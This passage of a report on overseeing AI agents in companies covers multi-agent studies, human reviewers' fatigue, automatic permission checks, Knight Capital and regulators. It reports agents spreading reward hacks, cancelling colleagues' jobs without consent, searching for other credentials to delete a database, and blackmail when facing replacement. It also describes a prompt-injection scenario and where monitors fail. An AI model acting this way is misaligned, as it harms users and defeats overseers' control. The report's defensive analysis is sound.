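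Companies can learn just as much from the arrangements that failed. The researchers tried telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program and should fix any fault it saw. This didn't reliably close the gap, perhaps because each coder could still leave the work to the other seven. Requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager did no better, because usually nobody had noticed a problem to report. Many companies give employees similar instructions about speaking up, but they shouldn't expect these to be enough for agents.

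Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help either, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The reviewers approved one part at a time, and eight parts that are each acceptable can still make a program that sends sick people home. A safety lead's job is to examine the combined result, whereas a reviewer, like the AI chief executive in Project Vend, approves what another agent submits.

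The effect of group chat varied widely around the average, depending on the model. The share of cases caught rose 54 percentage points with Mythos Preview, didn't change with Sonnet 4.6 and fell 3 points with Opus 4.6. A chat lets agents mention problems without making any of them responsible for looking for them.

Cheating can also spread between agents through shared channels. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected it.

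An agent that reads a rejected cheat learns how it works, however the cheat is labeled. Companies usually keep rejected work on file for people to learn from, and an auditor will need it, but companies could store it where other agents can't read it. Vaid also found that the habit carried over to new problems, so a company may also have to restart an exposed agent without its earlier notes.

For the heater company, the closest equivalent of the safety lead would be an agent with the power to put the combined plan on hold, and the chief executive could supply the written standard. This would be easy to try, but the evidence comes only from Claude models, and the lead was an AI agent in every case. Such an agent can examine the combined plan, but a person still has to answer for what the company does.

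### When each agent works for someone else

The agents in those teams had the same goals. In a company, the purchasing and marketing departments' agents may have different goals for the same budget. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios with up to five models. It compared a single coordinator that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent.

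In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for separate agents that could message one another and 7% for agents that couldn't communicate. The coordinator also did better when programmers shared a deadline for a software release and when patients' agents competed for appointments at a full clinic. When personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often.

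The causes varied. In the computing task, many agents never acted, and the problem grew with the size of the team. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted in teams of four but only 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents had a different fault. They stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, on average about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 never did this. Groups usually did better when agents interfered this way, so a company that measured only total output might reward an agent for cancelling a colleague's work.

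At the clinic, each urgent patient needed an appointment that day, which meant moving a routine one. Opus 5's agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead. In the harder version, a patient's details arrived over several calls. At least one agent had all the facts in 80% of the cases that Opus 5's teams missed there, so more communication would have done little for those patients. A firmer procedure helped by telling agents not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit and to book before ending the call. With the best set of instructions, the share of successful bookings rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

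In the personal assistant experiment, the user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the group's order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent placed the order before reading it. Letting only one lead agent place orders made no real difference, since the lead could make the same mistake. Paliskara and colleagues then had the software block each order until the agent had read its messages. When they reran Opus 5's failed attempts with this check, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% without it.

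A company should therefore find out why its agents fail to coordinate before it adds a lead. A single coordinator would need access to every department's systems, which conflicts with least privilege and would make one mistake much more damaging. In the computing task, with the two Claude models tested, a lead that could only advise the other agents still improved the results of teams of every size. A company could let such an agent read all the departments' plans without giving it permission to change anything.

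### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has proposed addressing some of this conduct in the model itself. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models and asked for comments (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). According to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, the 37-page draft should guide the development of models from 2027.

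THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This is the right rule for an agent like the one at PocketOS, which should have stopped and told somebody instead of searching for another credential.

However, like PocketOS's ban on destructive commands, the rule works only if the model recognises that it applies. Microsoft also hadn't yet used the draft in training, so nobody knows how well its models will follow it. The code won't govern other developers' models, which many companies use.

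If an agent properly gives up on 3% of 10,000 tasks, people still have to deal with those 300. A department that has cut staff to pay for the agent may not have enough people to do this, and a manager whose bonus depends on completed tasks will be tempted to loosen the rules. Before using such a model, a company should decide who will handle the failed tasks and stop counting every failure against the agent.

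The larger gap is that a rule against overstepping doesn't address agents that do too little. The coders in the hospital task didn't work around any rule when they kept to their own parts. Training that strongly rewards restraint might even make agents less likely to mention a fault in someone else's work, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Treating agents as insiders

*Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argues for controls that don't depend on the model behaving well. It compares models to insiders, people whose legitimate access lets them do serious harm. An insider needn't be malicious to do harm, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control. Nadella wants companies to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".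 A company might buy the model from a developer, but it would decide what the model may access and do, and enforce those limits with software outside the model.

Nadella also asks for tamper-proof records of every meaningful action and for an authorised person who can always stop a model mid-task. No model should be the only check on its own work. According to Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, he said in Sydney in November that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee does. Microsoft sells products for managing agents, so it would profit if companies agreed. The deletions at Amazon and PocketOS showed that he is still largely right, because narrow permissions limit the damage whether an agent cheats in 0.8% of tasks or 8%.

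The comparison with employees has limits. A company can deter an employee with the threat of dismissal, but in Anthropic's 2025 study the prospect of replacement set off the blackmail. Many firms cut off an employee's access before telling them they are being dismissed, and the same precaution makes sense for an agent that could learn of its replacement from company email.

Nadella sets aside "the hard problem of alignment", how to make a model's goals match its users' goals. Under his controls, an agent could therefore still do a lot of harm within its permissions. For example, an agent with a properly limited login could still place the $180,000 heater order. He recommends using models to test and verify one another, but warns that a company can end up with one opaque model monitoring another. He doesn't say who should have the authority to stop an agent, or how that person would know when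 to do so.

Permissions also don't make an agent act. Even if every coder in the hospital task had had its own login, narrow access and a complete log, the program would still have sent patients with sepsis home. An investigator could have used the log afterwards to establish that nobody had run the finished program. To prevent the harm, the hospital would have had to make somebody responsible for testing the finished program and keep it out of use until the test was done.

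## Studies of people who supervise agents

Making someone responsible for checking an agent's work helps only if that person is able to check it. Most research on whether people can do this concerns software developers, who adopted agents earlier than other professions and may answer dozens of requests from them in a day. Developers can usually test a change and reverse it, and they understand the technology better than most managers do. If they struggle to supervise agents, a purchasing or finance department will probably find it harder.

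### How developers check an agent's work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on hour-long interviews with 17 developers. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and nearly all 17 used agents several times a week. The researchers let the developers explain what oversight meant to them, then asked what they did before, during and after an agent's work.

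Developers did much of their work before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed on a plan with it, and divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately. Once the agent was running, they rarely watched it. Most never chose to look at its reasoning, and the others mostly skimmed it. They noticed trouble from rough signs, such as an agent taking unusually long. They watched so little partly because the tasks were small, and an agent often finished before there was much to watch. Even so, a company that relies on someone to stop an agent midway should check whether anyone is watching it.

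Developers did most of their checking afterwards, and they used shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although an agent may have written the tests too. Many skimmed the changes or the agent's summary of them. Developers also tended to trust the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One released a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when the answers matched, but two agents can easily make the same mistake, as Claudius and its AI chief executive did.

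The shortcuts are understandable because code takes longer to check when somebody else wrote it. One developer spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. When a reviewer asks for a correction, the agent may also change other parts of the code, so the reviewer has to read everything again. Some developers still did so, including one who approved every line because colleagues would rely on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another developer let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

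The study is small and relies on self-reports, so it can't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents worked for shorter periods. Longer tasks give a supervisor more to watch and a larger result to review, so the shortcuts have probably become more tempting since then.

### What people say and what they approve

A later survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), asked more developers about the requests that agents make before they change a file or run a command. The 107 people who answered these questions could choose more than one description of their habits: 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, though most said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete something.

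According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of requests were safe. The figure also leaves out work done with permission checks switched off, which is how a quarter of interactive sessions begin.

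The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste, since a developer can dislike a safe plan. But a plan also gives a person more to judge than a single command, which may look routine. This supports showing an executive the whole heater plan instead of asking about each action.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for newer users.

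Anthropic infers that experienced users have moved from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it counts against the idea that people stop paying attention. But interruptions would also rise if unapproved work went wrong more often. The figures also leave out mistakes that nobody interrupted.

Some of those mistakes appear in public complaints. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had told the agent to go ahead with everything. In 31, the agent's request for approval didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

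People outside software also often approve actions that go beyond the task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans who didn't work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond its task. People who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time. They made only 18 decisions each, so fatigue can't explain much of the approval rate.

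The 40% isn't quite an error rate, because some people may have welcomed the extra help. Most people (88%) let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35% let it read private messages. Still, an employee may approve an action because it seems useful, so a company shouldn't treat that approval as proof that the agent kept to its task.

### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

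In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, people who use an agent have to do their own work while judging the agent's plans and actions, which come faster than they can read them. They cope by trusting the system and approving quickly. As they do less of the underlying work, they lose the skill they would need to notice a mistake. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train models on them, the models may learn to produce whatever tired people approve.

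In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: as a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice for the rare cases that still need a person. The evidence that this also happens with AI agents is good for some steps of the argument and limited for others.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a system, leads people to accept what it proposes even when they have evidence that it is wrong. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this with an experiment in which 80 volunteers made 12 decisions each. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and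 the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request itself reveals the problem.

The researchers gave four groups different amounts of information.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
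| The same, with the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The 55% is mostly a result of poor information, because those reviewers often couldn't have known that the requests were unsafe. The 32.5% is closer to automation bias, since those reviewers approved unsafe requests with every fact they needed on the screen. Some may have tried to connect the events in the log and failed, so the experiment doesn't separate misplaced trust from the difficulty of the task.

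Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. Anthropic tested it by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The software never ran the command, even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

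The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so employees guarding their company's systems might do better. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the command appeared. Anthropic also sells the automatic check it compared with the testers. But even fresh reviewers missed five commands out of six, a result too poor to blame on these weaknesses alone.

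Evidence on loss of skill is weaker. Salerno and colleagues cite work by Balepur and colleagues in which students who used coding agents did better at first but understood the code less well. This suggests that agents can keep beginners from learning, but not that an experienced accountant who supervises an agent for two years will forget how to close the books. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but writing essays is even less similar to reviewing purchase orders.

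The last step, in which training makes the problem worse, is conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues call it a "potential" feedback loop, and it would require developers to reward approval without checking the quality of the approved work. Their argument is convincing about what happens to a reviewer during a long session. We don't yet know whether supervising agents does lasting damage to a reviewer's skills, but a company has good reason to guard against it, since it would discover the loss only when it needed those skills.

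People may not adapt to supervising agents as readily as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, whereas an agent acts, and its supervisor has to follow a plan of many steps while the agent carries it out. Practice is also unlikely to help a reviewer who has too many requests to read.

### How many reviewers a company needs

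Suppose a company's agents take 2,000 actions a day and the company sends 10% of them to people for review. Each of these 200 actions takes six minutes to check properly, which makes 20 hours of work a day. A reviewer can do perhaps five hours of careful checking a day, allowing for breaks, meetings and questions to colleagues, so the company needs four reviewers.

If the company has only three reviewers, they have 15 hours a day for 200 items, or 4.5 minutes each. They may clear the queue by reading less, even though nobody decided to lower the standard. If they spend six minutes on each item, they finish 150 a day and leave 50, so 250 are waiting by the end of a five-day week. Some of those may be orders that the company can no longer cancel for free.

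| Actions a day | Items for review | Reviewers needed at six minutes an item | Time per item with three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 200 | 4 | 4.5 minutes |
| 4,000 | 400 | 8 | 2.25 minutes |
| 8,000 | 800 | 16 | Just over 1 minute |

The number of actions can double in a week if another department connects its agents, but hiring and training four reviewers may take months. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes the general point that hiring adds capacity linearly at best, while the load can compound. The company could keep three reviewers spending six minutes on each item if it reviewed a smaller share of the actions, but at 4,000 actions a day they would cover only 3.75%.

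Better agents don't necessarily make fewer mistakes in total. If agents take 2,000 actions a day and get 2% wrong, they make 40 mistakes. If the error rate falls to 1.5% but the number of actions doubles, they make 60.

Sending more actions to the same reviewers can make a company less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 50 reviews and then becomes less reliable with each further review. 39% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer received all 125 actions in the test. That fell to 22% when software sent only the riskiest 72%, even though some dangerous actions then went ahead without review.

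This result follows from the assumption about fatigue, so a company would have to measure its own reviewers to learn how many items they can handle. Anthropic's experiment supports the assumption that people get worse, but not the assumption that they start out perfect.

### Remedies that researchers have tested or proposed

The most obvious remedy is to limit each reviewer's load. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) propose a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk and period. When the queue exceeds it, the company would slow the agents, pause less important ones or add reviewers. Nobody seems to have tested such a limit on people who supervise agents. An advantage is that a department that wants more from its agents would have to pay for the extra checking or wait.

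Planted errors are mistakes that a company deliberately puts in the review queue to test whether reviewers catch them. Reid and colleagues recommend them, as do Mitchell and colleagues. Anthropic's experiment shows that the method can expose very poor review, but researchers have not yet shown that it improves review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break, different duties or more training.

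In the company with 200 items a day, planting two errors a day would give 40 in a month of 20 working days. If the reviewers caught 30, the best estimate of their catch rate would be 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 86%. The company could detect a collapse in the catch rate within a month, but would need longer to notice a small decline. It should plant ordinary mistakes, such as an accrual based on last year's freight price, as well as absurd ones. Like Anthropic, it must make sure that a planted action can't go ahead even if someone approves it.

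Tests that plant errors for reviewers to find can easily turn into surveillance. If managers use the results to set bonuses, reviewers will learn to look for planted errors and perhaps miss real ones. Testing the whole team and its workload would give managers less reason to blame a reviewer who had two minutes for a six-minute job.

A company can also make waiting less disruptive by holding only the steps that depend on a pending approval. While a buyer considers the heater order, the agent could go on restocking kettles but not raise the heater price or move the promotion. The buyer would then feel less pressure to approve quickly. Deciding which steps depend on the approval is difficult, because purchasing software may treat the order and the promotion as unrelated. A person would have to define such links in advance for the most important processes.

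This is still a proposal, though some related research exists. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's progress during a task rather than only at the end. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that approval has to come before a payment, a message or another change that is hard to reverse. They examined 63 public documents about agents, chosen for their technical detail. Only six made clear where in the process a check took place, and two how to recover from a mistake. Vendors may have controls that they don't describe in public, so a buyer should ask for a diagram of where the agent stops.

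Reid and colleagues also recommend keeping some decisions for people, so that they stay engaged and keep their skills. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular practice without AI for the same reason. Neither group has tested this with agents, and it would add to staff costs. If people at the company above handled 20 cases a day themselves, at 15 minutes each, that would take five hours, which would fill the day of a fifth reviewer. The agent could also propose answers to the same 20 cases without acting on them, so that managers could compare its choices with those of people who hadn't seen its answers.

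Giving supervisors better information has more evidence behind it than any of these proposals. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from showing people the exact action, the user's instructions and a log of what the agent had done. Stating the combined effect as well seemed to help further, but that difference could be due to chance, and it didn't help at all in the small group of cases where the problem involved several earlier steps.

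Rules that users set in advance did worse than expected in Yan's experiment. One group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. They blocked less than the people who had no rules and decided on every action. A company shouldn't expect each employee to set these limits. Someone with authority over the process has to decide what an agent may never do, and the software has to enforce it.

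### Automatic checks in place of tired reviewers

AI developers make a strong case, however, that well-chosen automatic checks can outperform a tired person. In Anthropic's experiment, its automatic check blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that testers saw, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have caught 943. The check's performance also didn't decline as sessions grew longer.

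The check is a second AI model that examines an action before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. The agent therefore can't persuade it to agree, as Claudius may have done with its chief executive. One of the model's rules blocks an agent that starts searching for other credentials after a login error, as the agent at PocketOS did.

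Anthropic made this check the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans in August 2026. Cursor, which made the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, now does much the same for new users. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that Cursor's check blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that only about 7% of conversations are interrupted. Because of these defaults, many companies will move from human approval to automatic approval unless an administrator decides otherwise, and executives should know which setting their company uses.

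The reply is persuasive for obviously dangerous commands, but the 89% comes from that kind of command. Anthropic also tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. It missed about nine of them (17%). In most of those misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work may not want it to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic says the check doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

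A bad business decision would be even harder to catch. The $60,000 freight accrual did not look dangerous, and a second model that read the same outdated contract would probably have accepted it too.

Automatic checks also don't solve the problem of tired reviewers if they refer uncertain cases to a person. In another part of Yan's experiment, a model handled the routine actions and referred ten of the 18 to people, including all seven that went beyond the task. People still approved those seven 46% of the time. For actions that a company never wants, such as an agent adding a new supplier and paying it on the same day, the software should block the action instead of asking a person to approve it.

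## Knight Capital and the rule that has chief executives certify trading controls

Long before companies connected AI agents to their ledgers, stockbrokers had to control software that acted faster than people could review it. On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, an American broker, made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. A federal rule already required the firm to limit what such a program could do, and its chief executive had signed a certificate about those limits in March. The program contained no AI, so the case isn't evidence of how a model would behave, but it shows in unusual detail how a company failed to stop its own software.

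### One server out of eight

Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. Its router, a program called SMARS, divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the failure to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

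The abandoned code, Power Peg, had relied on a counter that stopped it once it had bought or sold all the shares a customer wanted. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. The move broke Power Peg, but nobody was using it, so the fault did no harm for seven years.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which would start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. The flag now started the new code on seven servers but still started Power Peg on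 the eighth.

Without its counter, Power Peg could not stop when an order was filled. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, Power Peg would buy 1,000 and keep buying. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the orders were filled, but it didn't send that information to SMARS.

Knight had a warning almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, one of its systems sent 97 automatic emails to a group of employees, naming SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them when they arrived.

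By the time SMARS stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which left it owing shares that it would have to buy back. The trading also affected other investors, as the price of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight made up more than half of the trading in them.

### Why nobody stopped it

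As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw a large position growing in an internal account that temporarily held trades Knight's systems couldn't match to an order. But the account also held positions from other sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where this one came from. Their main monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the account's limit. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so some of its figures that morning were wrong.

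Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Its technology team looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. The team probably suspected the new code because it was the latest change. Removing it made things worse, because flagged orders on those servers then started Power Peg as well.

Undoing the latest change often fixes software, but only if that change caused the problem. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped new orders whatever the cause, but it would also have held up genuine customer orders. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. A technician without written authority has good reason to try a smaller fix first, since an unnecessary shutdown is expensive and easy to blame on one person.

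The internal account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected that limit to the software that sent orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic block at $2 million might have stopped SMARS in about one second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of those positions, which on a $2 million position would have been about $140,000.

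### What the Market Access Rule requires

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. It covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that let clients do so through them. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) requires these brokers to have controls designed to "systematically limit" their financial exposure. The controls must block an order before it reaches the market if it looks like a mistake or would take a customer or the firm past a preset limit.

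The broker must also keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, with a few exceptions. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* describes one that lets a broker assign specific regulatory checks to a client that is also a broker, but only if the client is better placed to run them and isn't trading for its own account. A company that buys an agent could apply the same principle by not giving control of the agent's spending limits to any vendor that earns more when the agent does more.

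Knight met the requirement to run its own checks, but the SEC found that it broke most of the rule's other main requirements.

| Provision | What it requires | What Knight lacked |
|---|---|---|
| (b) | A documented system of controls and supervision | A complete description of its controls, a second check on new code and a plan for incidents |
| (c)(1)(i) | Automatic blocks on orders that exceed credit or capital limits | A limit for the whole firm that could stop orders |
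| (c)(1)(ii) | Automatic blocks on mistaken or duplicate orders | A comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it |
| (e)(1) | A review of the controls at least once a year | A review that asked what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned |
| (e)(2) | A yearly certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply | A certificate that said so |

Knight's weak reviews may be its most instructive failure. Its compliance department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking which controls were missing. In October 2011, a trading desk had mistakenly used test data to quote real prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added a line to a checklist, but didn't consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. A company would repeat this error if it responded to a deletion like the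 one at PocketOS by cancelling one token and leaving the others in place.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to examine its controls. The SEC (2013) announced that the case was its first under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it can't have added much to the firm's incentive to be careful. The SEC brought the case against the firm, not its chief executive.

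### What carries over to company agents

Companies could apply several of these controls to their AI agents. Where a check is placed matters most. Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS, and there was nothing wrong with the 212 orders. The error arose inside SMARS, after those checks. A company that reviews an agent's instructions but not its actions has the same gap. Accounting software can close part of that gap, for example by refusing to pay an invoice twice.

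A firm-wide limit would also help. In the heater case, the only spending limit was per order. If the purchasing software had also capped heater orders at $300,000 for the month, it would have held the second order, which took the total to $408,000, until someone reviewed it.

Power Peg also resembles the token that PocketOS's agent found. Both were leftovers that nobody needed, and they did no harm until new software came across them. Before connecting an agent, a company should remove code, logins and permissions that nobody uses.

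The analogy starts to fail when a company looks for a number to limit. SMARS only sent orders for shares, so Knight could have added them up in dollars and compared the total with the capital it was prepared to risk. An agent that can buy inventory, move a promotion and write to a licensing official takes actions with no common unit. A company can put a dollar value on the inventory, but any figure for a letter sent under a colleague's name would be invented. A limit of five such letters a day wouldn't help either, because the agent should send none. These actions need a ban or a person's approval.

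Mistakes are also easier to recognise in trading. Nobody at Knight would have defended repeatedly filling an order the customer had placed once, and a simple test for duplicates could have caught the error. By contrast, managers could argue for months about whether the heater plan was a mistake. A monthly cap would have alerted someone to the plan's cost, but no numeric limit could have settled whether to give up market share.

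Testing is also less reliable for agents. The fault in Power Peg did not change, and the SEC thought a retest in 2005 could have revealed it. An agent may pass a test and take different steps the next day, and its developer may replace the model after the test. A yearly review is therefore too infrequent for agents. A company should retest its controls whenever the model, tools or permissions change.

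Many agents are easier to control than SMARS in one respect, because they act more slowly. SMARS made about 1,500 trades a second, while a purchasing agent might place a few dozen orders a day. A person often has time to stop such an agent if something alerts them and they know they are allowed to.

### Thirty-five seconds to stop, thirty minutes to decide

In November 2026, OpenAI described a mechanism for stopping the models it runs in its own research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail. If Control Room itself goes down, the models' output stops, which is safer than letting it continue.

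The table shows how much difference that speed would have made at Knight. For simplicity, it assumes that the trades and losses built up evenly over the 45 minutes.

| Time until SMARS stops | Trades | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,500 | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 35 seconds | 52,000 | $86 million | $6 million |
| 30 minutes and 35 seconds | 2.7 million | $4.5 billion | $313 million |
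| 45 minutes | 4 million | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The third row is there because the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how staff make that decision. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it pages its safety, security and research teams, which have up to 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI may have shortened these times since August, but if both steps took the full 30 minutes, the order to pause would come an hour after detection, compared with the 45 minutes in Knight's case.

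OpenAI pauses a job after a serious alert unless the teams can show that nothing is wrong, whereas Knight's SMARS kept trading while employees investigated. This rule may be more useful to other companies than OpenAI's speed. An employee who follows it doesn't have to justify the pause. A company can write such a rule for its purchasing agent in an afternoon, though it will have to accept some unnecessary pauses.

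The monitoring needed to support such a rule is expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. At that rate, a company that spends $50,000 a month running its agents would pay another $10,000 a month to monitor them.

Control Room covers OpenAI's research work, so it won't stop an agent that a customer runs in its own finance department. The customer needs its own way to stop the agent, and should time it from the first sign of trouble, including the minutes people spend deciding. Even a 35-second stop would have been too slow for PocketOS, whose agent needed only nine seconds. For actions that fast, protection has to come from limits on what the agent can do. OpenAI also relies on such limits, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a model can reach, among its safeguards.

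### How financial regulators treat agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, first discussed the risks of AI agents in December 2025, in its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025), according to the law firm Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Brokers use FINRA's report to plan their compliance work for the year. FINRA's concerns included agents that act without human sign-off, exceed their intended authority or are hard to audit, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*.

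FINRA later asked brokers to describe how they use agents. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post about its observations, FINRA said it was creating no new requirements and that its existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. Its latest annual report, for 2027, again covers agents. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that FINRA wants brokers to tighten their controls on AI.

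An advantage of applying existing rules is that a broker can't escape its duties by replacing an employee or an older program with an agent. If an agent sends orders to an exchange, the Market Access Rule still requires a check before each one. But that rule applies only to trading. If the same agent changes customers' addresses or answers their complaints, the broker has to decide for itself what supervision is adequate, because the general supervision rules don't specify how many of those actions a person should review.

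Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, requires each senior manager to have a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. When a firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can penalise the manager personally if they show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. In November 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the regulators, reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when they use AI agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

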